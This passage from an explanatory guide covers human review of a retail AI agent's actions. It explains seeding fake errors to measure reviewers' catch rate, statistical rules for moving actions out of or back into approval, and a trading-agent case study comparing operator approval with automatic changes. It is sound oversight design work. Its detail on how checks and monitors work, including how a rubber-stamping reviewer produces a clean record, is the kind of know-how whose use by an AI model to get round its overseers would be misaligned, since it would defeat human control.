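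Two seeded errors a day would raise the share of wrong requests among the shop's 22 daily requests from 2% to about 10%, which probably makes the measured catch rate higher than it would be without the test. A shop that measures for two months and stops therefore shouldn't assume the rate will last. It should keep a few seeded errors in the queue permanently, covering every kind of action. If the errors cover only refunds, for example, reviewers may get better at spotting bad refunds but not bad supplier orders.

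Reviewers should know that tests happen but not when. The software shows them that a request was a test as soon as they decide on it, so they don't spend time looking into an invented supplier.

### How many seeded errors are enough

To estimate a catch rate q to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, a shop needs about

n = 1.96² × q × (1 − q) ÷ m²

seeded errors. For a catch rate near 50% and a margin of 10 percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or about 96.

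| Seeded errors | Margin at a 50% catch rate | Time at two a day | Cost of reviewing them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | 20 points | 12 days | $24 |
| 96 | 10 points | 48 days | $96 |
| 384 | 5 points | 192 days | $384 |

A margin of error of ten percentage points is precise enough for most decisions. If reviewers stop 48 of 96 seeded errors, the true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%, which puts the break-even loss between $83 and $125. A $2,000 supplier order is above that whole range, so it needs review, while a $20 refund is below it and doesn't.

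The margin applies to the combined results for both reviewers and all actions. Each reviewer gets 48 seeded errors, so the owner knows each reviewer's rate only to within 14 points and can't reliably rank two people who scored 45% and 55%.

### What seeded errors leave out

To estimate how often the agent is wrong, which a seeded test can't measure, somebody has to recheck real actions that reviewers approved, with more time and all the evidence. Suppose the shop receives 1,320 requests in 60 days, and its reviewers correctly reject 14. An employee then spends five minutes on each of 264 randomly chosen approved requests, about a fifth of the total approved, and finds three errors. That suggests about 15 errors among all the approved requests and 29 in total, for an agent error rate of 2.2% and a reviewer catch rate of 48%.

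This estimate uses real errors, but very few of them. Finding three errors in the sample is consistent with anywhere from 3 to 44 having got through, so the catch rate could be anywhere from 24% to 82%. The later checks help test whether the seeded errors were realistic. If reviewers stop 90% of seeded errors but the later checks suggest they stop only 40% of real ones, the seeded errors are probably too easy to spot.

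The shop should count false rejections separately. To find them, the reviewer who didn't make the decision rereads each rejected request a day later, without seeing who rejected it. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people catch more targets when targets are common, but they also raise more false alarms. Becker's students didn't raise more false alarms, but the shop should still compare false rejections before and after it starts seeding.

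The software records waiting time automatically. It should report the longest waits as well as the median, because a refund that waits from Friday evening until Monday barely moves the median. Reid and colleagues also suggest tracking how long reviewers keep a request open. If a reviewer takes three seconds to approve a price that depends on an invoice, they didn't open the invoice.

### When the catch rate turns out to be low

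Suppose the shop's test finds a catch rate of 13.6%, the figure for Anthropic's testers, instead of the 50% it had assumed. The break-even loss is then about $368 instead of $100, and each $1 review saves only about a quarter as much:

| Request | Loss if wrong | Saved per review at 50% | Saved per review at 13.6% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refund | $150 | $1.50 | $0.41 |
| Refund | $300 | $3.00 | $0.82 |
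| Parka priced at $8.40 overnight | $605 | $6.05 | $1.65 |
| Supplier order | $2,000 | $20.00 | $5.44 |

Reviewing either refund now costs more than it saves. Reviewing the supplier order is still worthwhile, but the reviewer misses 86% of wrong orders, so the owner should rely on a hard limit.

Before releasing the refunds from review, the owner could try slower reviews. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* checked drafts containing twelve figures. It caught about a third of the seeded errors when it could look up one figure, and all of them when it could look up nine. People may not benefit from extra time in the same way, but the owner can easily test this. A four-minute review costs $2. If it raises the catch rate from 13.6% to 40%, the break-even loss falls to $250, so reviewing a $300 refund would save more than it costs, but reviewing a $150 refund still wouldn't.

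### Moving an action to the low-risk tier

Suppose reviewers have approved 300 price cuts of up to 5% and found no mistakes. By the rule of thumb used earlier, the error rate is at most 3 ÷ 300, or 1%, with 95% confidence. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who study the side effects of treatments, pairs the same rule with the question of how thoroughly anyone looked for problems.

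If reviewers notice only half the errors, 300 reviews are worth 150 perfect ones, and the bound on the true error rate doubles to 2%. In general,

p ≤ 3 ÷ (n × q).

If reviewers catch 13.6% of errors, 300 reviews that find no errors are compatible with an error rate of about 7%. Vets make a similar allowance for missed cases when they test a sample of animals to show that a disease is absent. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* lists formulas that allow for tests that miss some infections.

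A single error doesn't have to end the attempt, but it raises the number of reviews needed. The 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the shop needs roughly 475 reviews to reach the same 2% bound.

The owner can use this to decide when to promote an action. A review saves p × q × L on average, and with a clean record, p × q is at most 3 ÷ n. Once n reaches **3 × L ÷ c**, review costs at least as much as it saves.

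| Action | Loss if wrong | Clean reviews needed at $1 each | Time in the invented shop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price cut of up to 5% | $20 | 60 | 30 days at two a day |
| Refund | $150 | 450 | 75 days at six a day |
| Supplier order | $2,000 | 6,000 | Over four years at four a day |

The last row means that supplier orders of this size stay in the approval tier, whatever the agent's record.

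This rule no longer includes the catch rate, so it is dangerous to use alone. A reviewer who accepts everything unread will also produce a clean record. Ending that person's reviews would let no additional errors through, but the existing errors would continue. The invented shop therefore promotes an action only if the latest seeded test also showed a catch rate of at least 50% for that kind of action. At a 50% catch rate, the error rate could be as high as 10% after 60 clean reviews, so even the small price cuts need at least 300.

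The reviews must also cover the conditions in which the agent will act alone. Three hundred price cuts from one quiet month are weak evidence of how well the agent will set prices in a busy December, and 300 prices from a single import may all be right or all be wrong for the same reason.

After promotion, a randomly chosen one in ten small price cuts still goes to a person. Reid and colleagues recommend reserving some decisions for people so that they keep the skill to judge them. The agent makes the other small cuts without approval, up to ten a day, but larger cuts still need approval.

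### Moving it back

The software moves an action back to approval automatically, but only the owner can promote it again. The agent can't edit the tier list.

| Event | What changes | When the old tier returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permanent losses above $200 in a week from one kind of action | That action needs approval | The owner has found and fixed the cause |
| New model, new tool or rewritten instructions | Actions promoted on their record need approval, and the refund limit falls from $100 to $50 | The new version has earned its own record; the refund limit returns after two clean weeks |
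| New returns, price or guarantee policy | Actions that apply the policy need approval | Staff have checked 100 cases under the new policy |
| Sales peak | Small price cuts need approval | The day after the peak |

When the shop changes models, it needs to start a new record because the old one is for a different agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends repeating an evaluation whenever the agent, its tools, its environment or the mix of cases changes. Before switching, the shop can run the new model on 300 past requests with known answers, with its tools disconnected. After the switch, lowering the refund limit to $50 adds ten reviews a day, which take 20 of the 36 spare minutes.

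During a sales peak, wrong prices reach more buyers, which is a reason to require more approvals, but reviewers have less time. If a sale tripled all the work in the first table, the staff would need 612 minutes and have only 240. The agent therefore stops proposing product pages and bulk edits during the sale, and the owner brings in temporary help for handoffs. Without that help, the shop should freeze prices before the sale instead of asking exhausted staff to approve changes.

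Small mistakes shouldn't by themselves move an action back to a stricter tier, because the shop already accepted that a few would happen. Suppose staff check 100 low-risk actions a month and expect up to two errors. If the true error rate were still 2%, there would be five or more errors in about 5% of months, compared with 98% of months if the rate had risen to 10%. Five errors in a month is therefore a reasonable trigger, provided staff notice them.

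### A trading agent with and without approval

No shop has published a comparison of the same agent before and after promotion. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes the closest case, an agent that traded with pretend money at real market prices. Each night, the agent reviewed its day and proposed changes to its trading rules. For two and a half weeks in August 2026, its operator had to approve each of these changes. For the next five weeks, they took effect automatically if they passed the software's checks.

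| | With approval | Without approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes the agent proposed | 6 | 56 |
| Changes the software's checks rejected | 0 | 0 |
| Changes the operator vetoed | 2 | Not applicable |
| Time until a decision or automatic change | Median 8.8 hours, longest 80.7 | About two minutes |

Both vetoes concerned proposals to buy computer-chip shares after their prices had risen. The proposals broke no rule and were coherently reasoned, but the operator believed chip prices move in cycles and wanted to wait. A shop owner may similarly disagree with a price of $57.80 for a coat. Software can check that the price is above the minimum, but the owner may know that a cold week is coming.

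The operator kept reviewing after approval ended. Of the 19 trading rules that the agent added on its own, the operator later removed 11, after a median of eight days. A removal doesn't prove that the rule was bad, since the operator sometimes reorganised a strategy for other reasons. A shop would take about 4,000 orders in eight days, so only actions that can safely stay in place that long could wait for such a slow check.

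Zhang had a loss limit. If the account's value fell by more than a set fraction from its peak, every change would need approval again until a person reset the limit. The account never fell that far, so Zhang's experience doesn't show whether the limit would have worked.

The most worrying failure involved no proposal. Four trading strategies sat in draft for days, unmonitored and with their automatic stop-loss orders inactive, while every screen looked normal. The operator found the problem by checking manually. A shop's approval page should show when the software last checked prices and refunds, because an empty queue can mean a quiet day or a broken connection.

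The evidence is also weak because the operator was an author of the paper, no real money was at stake, and the market changed between the two periods. Zhang doesn't claim that either arrangement was safer. Zhang expects the division of work between software and people to carry over to other agents, but not the particular thresholds.

For retail, the most useful parts are the rule that an agent can't raise its own authority and the loss limit that only a person can reset. But the limit needs different signals in a shop, because a trading account shows a loss within minutes, while a shop may not lose money on a bad batch of kettles until customers start returning them weeks later. The invented shop therefore watches refunds, complaints and profit per order as well as recorded losses.

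The owner also tests the loss limit before relying on it. On a quiet morning, the owner lowers the limit from $200 to $1 and enters a $2 test loss. The next small price cut should stop at the gate and stay there until the owner restores the $200 limit.
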